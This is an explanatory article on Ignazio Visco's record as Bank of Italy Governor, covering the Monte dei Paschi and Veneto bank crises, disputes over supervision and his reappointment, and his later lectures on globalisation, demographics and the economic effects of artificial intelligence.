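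It also reported that MPS used two complicated deals, known as Alexandria and Santorini, to spread losses over several years. The deals stayed hidden until late 2012 and led to about €700 million of losses in that year's accounts. Prosecutors reconstructed the deals with the Bank's supervisors and IVASS, the insurance supervisor, whose joint board Visco chaired from 2013 to 2023. In a February speech, Visco (2013) pointed out that banks can use derivatives to hide the effect of earlier transactions from both supervisors and investors.

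A few weeks before, he had told CNBC in Davos that there was no doubt MPS was "stable", ForexLive reported. This was too optimistic. MPS needed €3.9 billion of state-backed loans, which it later repaid, and by 2015 bad loans were 34.8 per cent of its lending, almost twice the national figure. A European stress test in 2016 showed that a severe downturn would wipe out its capital. MPS tried to raise up to €5 billion but could not find enough investors.

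The state stepped in the next year through a "precautionary recapitalisation", an exception to the bail-in rules for banks that are still solvent. The Commission approved it on 4 July 2017. The state paid €3.9 billion of the €8.1 billion in new capital, and the other €4.2 billion came from converting subordinated bonds into shares. The state also set aside up to €1.5 billion to give small savers ordinary bonds in place of those shares. In all, it was to spend €5.4 billion and own almost 70 per cent of the bank.

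Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mps* (2026) reports that the state has since given up control, and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Intesa* reports that Intesa Sanpaolo was trying to buy MPS in October 2026. The next month Visco claimed some of the credit for the bank's survival. "We saved it by negotiating with Europe," he told the newspaper QN, in an interview excerpted in Zazoom's *Visco e gli anni in Bankitalia* (2026). His claim has some merit, since Italian negotiators had helped to get the exception into the European rules. But taxpayers and bondholders supplied the money, and the rescue came almost ten years after the Antonveneta purchase.

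### The dispute over supervision

Critics said the Bank of Italy noticed problems late and was too gentle with the banks it supervised. Visco replied that supervisors have to establish facts before they act and lack a prosecutor's powers. In Corriere della Sera's *La nostra battaglia per le banche italiane, ma l'Europa non ha ascoltato* (2017), he said his inspectors had gone through individual loans and punished many managers.

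The MPS case supports his point about powers. In late 2011 the Bank wanted MPS's general manager to leave but could not legally remove him, so it had to put pressure on MPS, which let him go with about €4 million. Supervisors then fined the directors and auditors €1.3 million over the payment. The Bank gained the power to remove bank executives only at the end of 2015.

This defence is weaker for Vicenza. The Bank discovered the loans for shares at Veneto Banca in mid-2013, which was a good reason to look for them at a similar bank nearby. But it did not find them at Vicenza until early 2015, and until then it had considered Vicenza about average. Vicenza had been making large loans of this kind for years, and inspectors had examined its lending in 2012. Articolo 1 MDP, which is often sympathetic to the Bank, calls the failure to see Vicenza's problems one of the Bank's main weaknesses.

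The Bank's handling of the share prices is even harder to defend. After inspections in 2009, it criticised how both banks set them, and the banks adopted new procedures, but the shares remained overpriced until the end of 2016. Meanwhile the Bank was pressing both banks to raise capital, which they did in 2013 and 2014 by selling shares at those prices. Savers therefore paid too much, even though the Bank knew about the pricing problem.

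Investors were supposed to learn about such risks from prospectuses, which Consob, the financial markets regulator, approves. The inquiry found that Consob approved Vicenza's 2013 prospectus without hearing from the Bank about the weakness of its capital. Visco answered that Consob knew when each inspection began and ended, and that the Bank could not refuse its requests for information. But Consob can hardly ask about a problem it does not know exists, and Visco accepted that the two could communicate better.

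Visco also blamed European rules. Eunews reports his complaint that bail-in came without enough time to adjust and covered bonds that banks had already sold to the public, so someone who bought a bond in 2010 could not have known that the rules would change. In March 2013 the Bank and the finance ministry had proposed limiting bail-in to new bonds with an explicit warning in the contract, but other governments did not agree. This is his best argument about who lost money, but it does not explain why the banks failed. Italy also adopted the bail-in directive 11 months late.

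He told the inquiry that the crises had cost the Italian state about €13 billion, or 0.8 per cent of GDP, compared with 7.2 per cent in Germany and 4.5 per cent in the euro area. The inquiry accepted that the public cost was low but pointed out that other banks and savers had paid too. The total loss is the same if the state pays less because bondholders pay more.

Visco admitted that the authorities had taken too long to settle the crises. His one stated regret was that the Bank had not started collecting detailed data on bad loans before 2015. Five of the inquiry's members disagreed with its conclusions and presented their own report, *Relazione di minoranza* (Sibilia, Ruocco and colleagues, 2018). In *Banche e finanza dopo la crisi* (2018), Visco again attributed the banks' difficulties to the recessions and said bad management had made them worse. He published a book, *Anni difficili*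 ("Difficult Years"), the same year.

### The fight over the second term

In January 2015 prosecutors in Spoleto began investigating Visco over the special administration of Banca Popolare di Spoleto, a small bank whose shareholders had taken legal action over its sale. A judge dropped the case in September 2016 at the prosecutor's request.

His first term ended in October 2017, four months after the Veneto banks closed. That month the Democratic Party, the largest in the government, put forward a motion in Parliament calling for new leadership at the Bank. Its leader, the former prime minister Matteo Renzi, opposed a second term for Visco.

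But Parliament does not choose the Governor. Prime Minister Paolo Gentiloni, who belonged to the same party, proposed Visco anyway, and the Bank's high council supported the nomination. President Sergio Mattarella signed the decree on 27 October, giving Visco another six-year term.

Renzi's government had an awkward link to the crises through Maria Elena Boschi, a minister whose father was a vice-president of Banca Etruria. Articolo 1 MDP, a political rival of Renzi's, lists several occasions on which she or other people close to Renzi showed an interest in the bank's future. Blitz Quotidiano reports that Visco told the inquiry Renzi had asked him about Etruria in 2014 and got no answer. Renzi's interest in Etruria has no bearing on whether the Bank supervised Vicenza properly.

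Visco also had to answer a prosecutor's suggestion that the Bank had pushed Etruria to let Vicenza buy it. He said the Bank had never pressured anyone to help Vicenza. Articolo 1 MDP says no document shows any such pressure. The Bank did tell Etruria in 2013 to give up its independence and find a partner, but Visco said choosing the partner was up to the banks.

The League and the Five Star Movement, which governed together from 2018, were no friendlier to Visco. The League's leader, Matteo Salvini, had earlier said that in a normal country Visco would be in jail, according to Blitz Quotidiano. In March 2019 Parliament created a second banking inquiry. Mattarella signed the law but wrote to the heads of both chambers to point out that it covered every bank, including those with no part in the crises (AGI, 2019). In *La tutela politica che torna*, the jurist Cassese (2019) objected that Parliament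 was putting a whole industry and its supervisors on trial without separating the guilty from the innocent.

### What to do with small banks

Visco wanted European rules to give authorities more choice when a smaller bank fails. Once they declare a bank failing, they either resolve it, if that is in the public interest, or liquidate it. Italy used to have a stage in between, when administrators could look for a buyer and a deposit guarantee fund could help. Of the 36 small banks that went through special administration between 2011 and 2015, 17 found a market solution and the rest went into liquidation.

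He proposed letting deposit guarantee funds help a bank in difficulty without automatically starting a resolution. This can be cheaper than waiting for the bank to close. If the four banks had gone into liquidation in 2015, the other banks would have had to pay protected depositors almost €13 billion, compared with the €4 billion in cash and guarantees that the resolution fund provided. They would have recovered some of the €13 billion by selling the four banks' assets, so the saving was smaller than the difference.

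He also wanted governments to be able to support an orderly liquidation with public money if a closure threatened the economy, as Italy did in Veneto. Investors may take more risks if they expect the state to step in. Visco thought such support should be exceptional and temporary. He wanted banks to have enough loss-absorbing bonds that a failure would be less likely to need public money or threaten other banks.

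## What has he done since leaving office, and what does he say about artificial intelligence?

Fabio Panetta, who had been on the ECB's executive board, took over as Governor on 1 November 2023. Visco became Honorary Governor, and six weeks later he lectured on Europe's future at the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, where he is a corresponding member. Business24 reports that at a symposium in Visco's honour, Panetta named three problems that Visco cared about: globalisation was reversing, the monetary union was incomplete, and Italy could easily slip back into low growth. Most of Visco's later books and lectures are about globalisation and growth.

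His CV lists honorary degrees from Trieste (2015) and Naples (2016), the honorary title of professor emeritus from Rome's Tor Vergata university (2018), and the rank of Knight Grand Cross in the Order of Merit of the Italian Republic. LEAP, a centre for European policy research at Luiss University in Rome, appointed him to its Scientific Council in 2026.

### The crisis of globalisation

*La crisi della globalizzazione* (Visco, 2026), or "The Crisis of Globalisation", is an expanded version of a lecture he gave in Brescia on 17 February 2026. His CV gives the publication year as 2025, but the publisher's copyright date is 2026.

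Visco thinks the optimism of the 1990s was excessive but not baseless. Since 1990 world trade has more than quadrupled, output per head has doubled, and the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen from 2 billion to about 700 million. But sub-Saharan Africa gained little, and rich countries lost factory jobs. Workers there blamed imports more than automation, and governments did too little to compensate them. He dates the crisis of globalisation to the financial crash of 2008, long before Donald Trump's second-term tariffs. Trade has slowed and partly shifted between countries since then, but it has not collapsed.

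Trump's government justifies the tariffs by pointing to America's debts to the rest of the world. Visco accepts that the imbalance is real. Foreigners own more in the United States than Americans own abroad, by about 90 per cent of a year's American GDP. A little over half of this gap comes from accumulated deficits, mostly in trade. Of the rest, a sixth comes from the stronger dollar and five sixths, or roughly a third of GDP, from the rising value of American companies that foreigners partly own. This rise reflects the success of American technology firms, so it is a poor argument for taxing imports.

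The power of these firms worries him. Di Blasio, in *Impariamo dall'austerity del 1973*, reports him saying in Florence that the seven largest had grown from 15 per cent of the American stock market to more than a third in twenty years. In the book, Visco fears that the world will be caught between American near-monopolies and similar Chinese groups under state control. The American firms also do much of their research in-house with academic scientists, so knowledge that others could have used stays private. AI comes up mainly as a means of distorting facts and spreading disinformation.

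Visco does not expect worldwide cooperation to return soon. He suggests that coalitions of willing countries, led by the European Union, agree on one subject at a time, such as climate, trade or technical standards. He was blunter in an interview with Occorsio, *L'Ue si metta al centro di nuove alleanze*, where he wanted a new organisation of trade without the United States. The economist Innocenzo Cipolletta asks in Corriere della Sera (2026) how far the EU's model would work worldwide. Visco himself considers the EU too fragmented at present to lead such coalitions.

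### Knowledge as the missing investment

Visco made his argument about technology before he became interested in AI. In *Investire in conoscenza* ("Investing in Knowledge", 2009), he blamed Italy's weak productivity growth on its low spending on research, education and training. He had studied the "new economy" of the internet at the OECD, and now asked why Italy had benefited so little from it.

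Italy spends less than 1.5 per cent of GDP on research and development. In *Capitale umano e innovazione*, Visco (2024) attributes most of the gap with other rich countries to private firms, many of which are too small to bear the fixed costs. A laboratory that costs €1 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a firm with sales of €1 billion, but 20 per cent at a firm with sales of €5 million. Italy also has about six researchers for every thousand people in work, compared with almost ten in the average OECD country.

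Visco half admits a weakness in his thesis when he writes that low investment in knowledge both causes slow productivity growth and results from it. If Italian firms do not want skilled people, more graduates will not help much, and many will emigrate, as they already do.

In the Lincei lecture of December 2023, *Un futuro per l'Europa*, he extended the argument to the whole EU. He described AI as one of several general-purpose technologies, which change work in most sectors as steam and electricity did. He argued that Europe used to lag in particular industries and could make up for it in others, but is now late in adopting technologies that every industry uses, so catching up may be harder than in the 1960s. European companies account for less than 18 per cent of research spending by the world's 2,500 biggest corporate research investors, and American companies for 40 per cent. He conceded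 that Europe's gap with the United States in output per worker had narrowed slightly over the previous decade, so he was mostly worried about the future.

In *Perché i tempi stanno cambiando* ("Why Times Are Changing", 2015), Visco asked whether the digital revolution would differ from the past two centuries of technological change, which destroyed many jobs but left far more people in work and better off. He has since asked the same question about AI.

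### The growth sum

He took this up in Turin on 12 November 2025, in a lecture in memory of the economist Onorato Castellino. Visco (2025), in *Un sostenibile “lungo periodo”?*, begins with population, because it determines how badly Italy needs new technology. He reports an exercise by the Bank of Italy that splits output per head into three parts:

output per head = output per worker × share of working-age people in work × working-age share of the population

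The exercise holds output per worker and the employment rate constant and changes only the population. Italy's statistical office expects the number of residents to fall by about 4 million by 2050, and the number aged 15 to 64 to fall by more than 7 million. In round numbers:

| | Today | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Population (million) | 59 | 55 |
| Aged 15 to 64 (million) | 37 | 30 |
| Working-age share | 63% | 55% |
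| Output per head (today = 100) | 100 | 87 |
| Total output (today = 100) | 100 | 81 |

Visco puts the loss at about 0.6 per cent of output per head a year, or about a sixth by 2050. A sixth is a little high, since 0.6 per cent a year compounds to 14 per cent over 25 years. Total output falls further, to about four fifths of today's, because the population also shrinks. Even this forecast assumes that the birth rate recovers somewhat and that Italy has net immigration of about 200,000 people a year until 2040.

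He did a similar calculation in 2008 and concluded that Italians would have to work more, in greater numbers and for longer. There is room for more people to work, since about two thirds of working-age Italians have a job or are looking for one, compared with three quarters in the EU. With a working-age population of 30 million, Italy would have a labour force of 20 million at its current rate and 22.5 million at the EU's, compared with nearly 25 million today. Matching the EU's rate would mean bringing many more women and young people into work, and would still make up only about half the loss.

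Visco therefore concludes that productivity must rise, and he quotes Andrea Brandolini, whose work at the Bank he draws on, as saying the same. The conclusion is firmer for total output than for living standards. If Italy matched the EU's participation rate, output per head would end up only about 2 per cent below today's. But incomes would have stood still for 25 years while the cost of pensions and care rose. The official projections in which Italy can afford its ageing population assume economic growth of 1.2 or 1.3 per cent a year. With the larger labour force, reaching that rate would require output per worker to grow by about 1.6 per cent a year. Output per hour in Italy has hardly grown since 2000.

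### Workers and horses

Visco then asks how machines will affect workers, and returns to an argument from around 1980. The economist Wassily Leontief expected enormous unemployment and compared workers with horses, which had been replaced by tractors, cars and lorries. Visco contrasts him with Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, who thought relative prices would keep both people and machines fully employed, however productive the machines became.

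Both were partly right. Suppose a machine costs €4 an hour and does the work of two people. Employers will pay a person no more than €2 an hour for that job. People can still find work at that wage, or move to jobs that machines do less well, so Simon is right that nobody has to be idle. But €2 may not be enough to live on. Farmers gave up their horses when the animals' work became worth less than their feed. Simon accepted that wages could fall too far for a while, though he thought automation might eventually raise them.

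The computer scientist Nils Nilsson was less sure. He thought it would be foolish to slow automation down, but wanted people to lose their jobs gradually. He suggested job sharing, a shorter working week, and more income from sources other than work, such as shares and government transfers. These proposals address the flaw in Leontief's comparison of workers with horses, since people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote on how to tax them.

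Visco does not fully side with any of them. He expects AI to raise productivity, probably by a lot in the long run. He says there is perhaps no reason for alarm about the number of jobs. He is much more worried about who gets the income and about the power of a few multinational companies, and thinks no one should play down these risks. In a footnote he cites his former teacher Caffè, who in 1967 drew attention to an American commission's finding that high unemployment came from passive government policy and was not an inevitable result of new technology.

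His concern with distribution goes back to the same period. In Nuova Antologia (2025) he recalls that monetarism put him off as a student because it seemed to ignore unemployment, inequality and people's different starting points.

Italy's shrinking labour force makes Leontief's fear less pressing there. If there are 5 million fewer workers, a machine that does a worker's job may be filling a vacancy. Visco makes this point about robots and manual work, but it is less convincing for AI, because a system that drafts contracts does not help a care home that cannot find nurses.

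Visco still recommends education as the remedy, as he did in 2009, but he now wants it to be broader. He says people who build or work directly with AI need science, engineering and mathematics. Everyone else should learn how to learn, he says, citing the economist Christopher Pissarides, and should also study the humanities or economics, because nobody can tell which skills will last. This advice is sensible, but it is the least developed part of the lecture. The case for more schooling used to depend on machines replacing routine work and making educated people more valuable. If AI also does educated people's work, it may not make them more valuable, and Visco does not explain why broader learning would protect their pay.

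### How much could AI add?

In one footnote Visco cites two estimates of AI's effect on productivity, without giving their figures or choosing between them. They are very far apart. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect within ten years by the average saving in costs:

4.6 per cent of the work × 14.4 per cent saved = about 0.66 per cent

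He treats this as an upper limit for the whole decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same method in *AI and growth* but read the evidence on both numbers differently. Their estimates run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about as much in one year as Acemoglu expects in ten. When they compare AI with earlier technological revolutions, they get 0.8 to 1.3 points a year.

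By Visco's calculation, even if Italy matched the EU's participation rate, it would need productivity to grow by about 0.4 per cent a year just to keep total output where it is. Acemoglu's figure would cover about a sixth of that. Aghion and Bunel's median would cover all of it, but is less than half of the 1.6 per cent that the pension projections require. Acemoglu's figure may be too high for Italy, because it is for the United States and Italian firms have been slow to adopt new technology. But he relied on experiments with early chatbots, and AI has become far more capable since then, so his estimate of the share of work affected is probably too low.

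Evidence from 2026 has not settled the matter. Intesa Sanpaolo's *L'impatto dell'IA sull'economia* still finds a wide range of estimates. In Banca d'Italia's *Considerazioni finali del Governatore* (2026), Panetta says AI played an important part in American growth of more than 2 per cent in 2025, through the building of data centres. This construction is investment spending, which raises GDP immediately, whether or not the firms that use AI later produce more per worker.

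Panetta sounds more confident than Visco. At a conference on 2 July, Panetta (2026), in *La finanza per l'innovazione e l'intelligenza artificiale come leve per lo sviluppo*, called AI, innovation and finance essential to growth in Italy and Europe. The Bank's research suggests that the gains will not be automatic. A paper it published in 2026, *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, favours helping firms adopt AI and supporting specialised suppliers over loosely targeted subsidies. It also recommends clear rules, shared data and easier access to computing power. These proposals fit Visco's view that Italy's problem is adoption, but they rely less on schools and universities than his do.

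### The lectures of 2026

In 2026 Visco gave lectures devoted to AI. On 3 February he spoke in Pisa on economic policy and artificial intelligence, according to the Scuola Normale Superiore's poster. His lecture at the Lincei on 8 May had the same title, with the addition of "notes on risks and opportunities", according to Accademia dei Lincei's *Politica economica e intelligenza artificiale* (2026). On 3 October he joined a panel in Lanciano on economic, social and educational policies for AI, which Radio Radicale recorded. The other speakers were the physicist Giorgio Parisi, Francesco Profumo and Fabrizio Barca, with whom Visco had written about sheltered services in 1991.

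The Lincei published a summary of the May lecture, *The AI and the global economy*, in its own words. It sounds more alarmed than Visco's Turin text. According to the Academy's summary, AI could change the economy ten times faster than the internet did, and it threatens skilled and middle-class jobs because it can do demanding mental work. Most people's real wages could stagnate even as productivity rises, with the gains going to the owners of data and computing infrastructure. Visco had already stressed distribution in Turin, but the threat to skilled jobs is much more prominent in the summary. He may have become more worried in the six months between the two, or the Academy may have sharpened his message. The "ten times faster" claim is hard to test because it depends on what counts as change.

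The summary also covers finance, which he had left out in Turin. If many investors use similar models, they may react alike. Suppose twenty funds use models that recommend selling a bond once its price drops by 2 per cent. The first sales push the price down further, the other funds sell too, and a small fall becomes a crash. Many of these models are also opaque, so a bank or public authority may be unable to explain decisions based on them. The Academy reports that Visco wants regulators to act early and people to supervise the systems and deal with their errors. Human supervision is practical for loans, since a bank can take a day to check one, but much harder for automated trading, which may do damage before anyone can check it.

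For Europe, according to the summary, he recommended more innovative start-ups and suggested joint research centres. The second idea already had support at the Accademia dei Lincei. According to the academy's *Un centro europeo per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), Parisi and other scientists had discussed a European AI centre there on 26 February with Anna Maria Bernini, the research minister. The academy took CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as the model for the centre. Such a centre could keep scientists in Europe and publish work that companies would keep secret. But Visco complained in 2023 that European firms are slow to use new technologies as well as to invent them, and a laboratory would do little to help firms use them.
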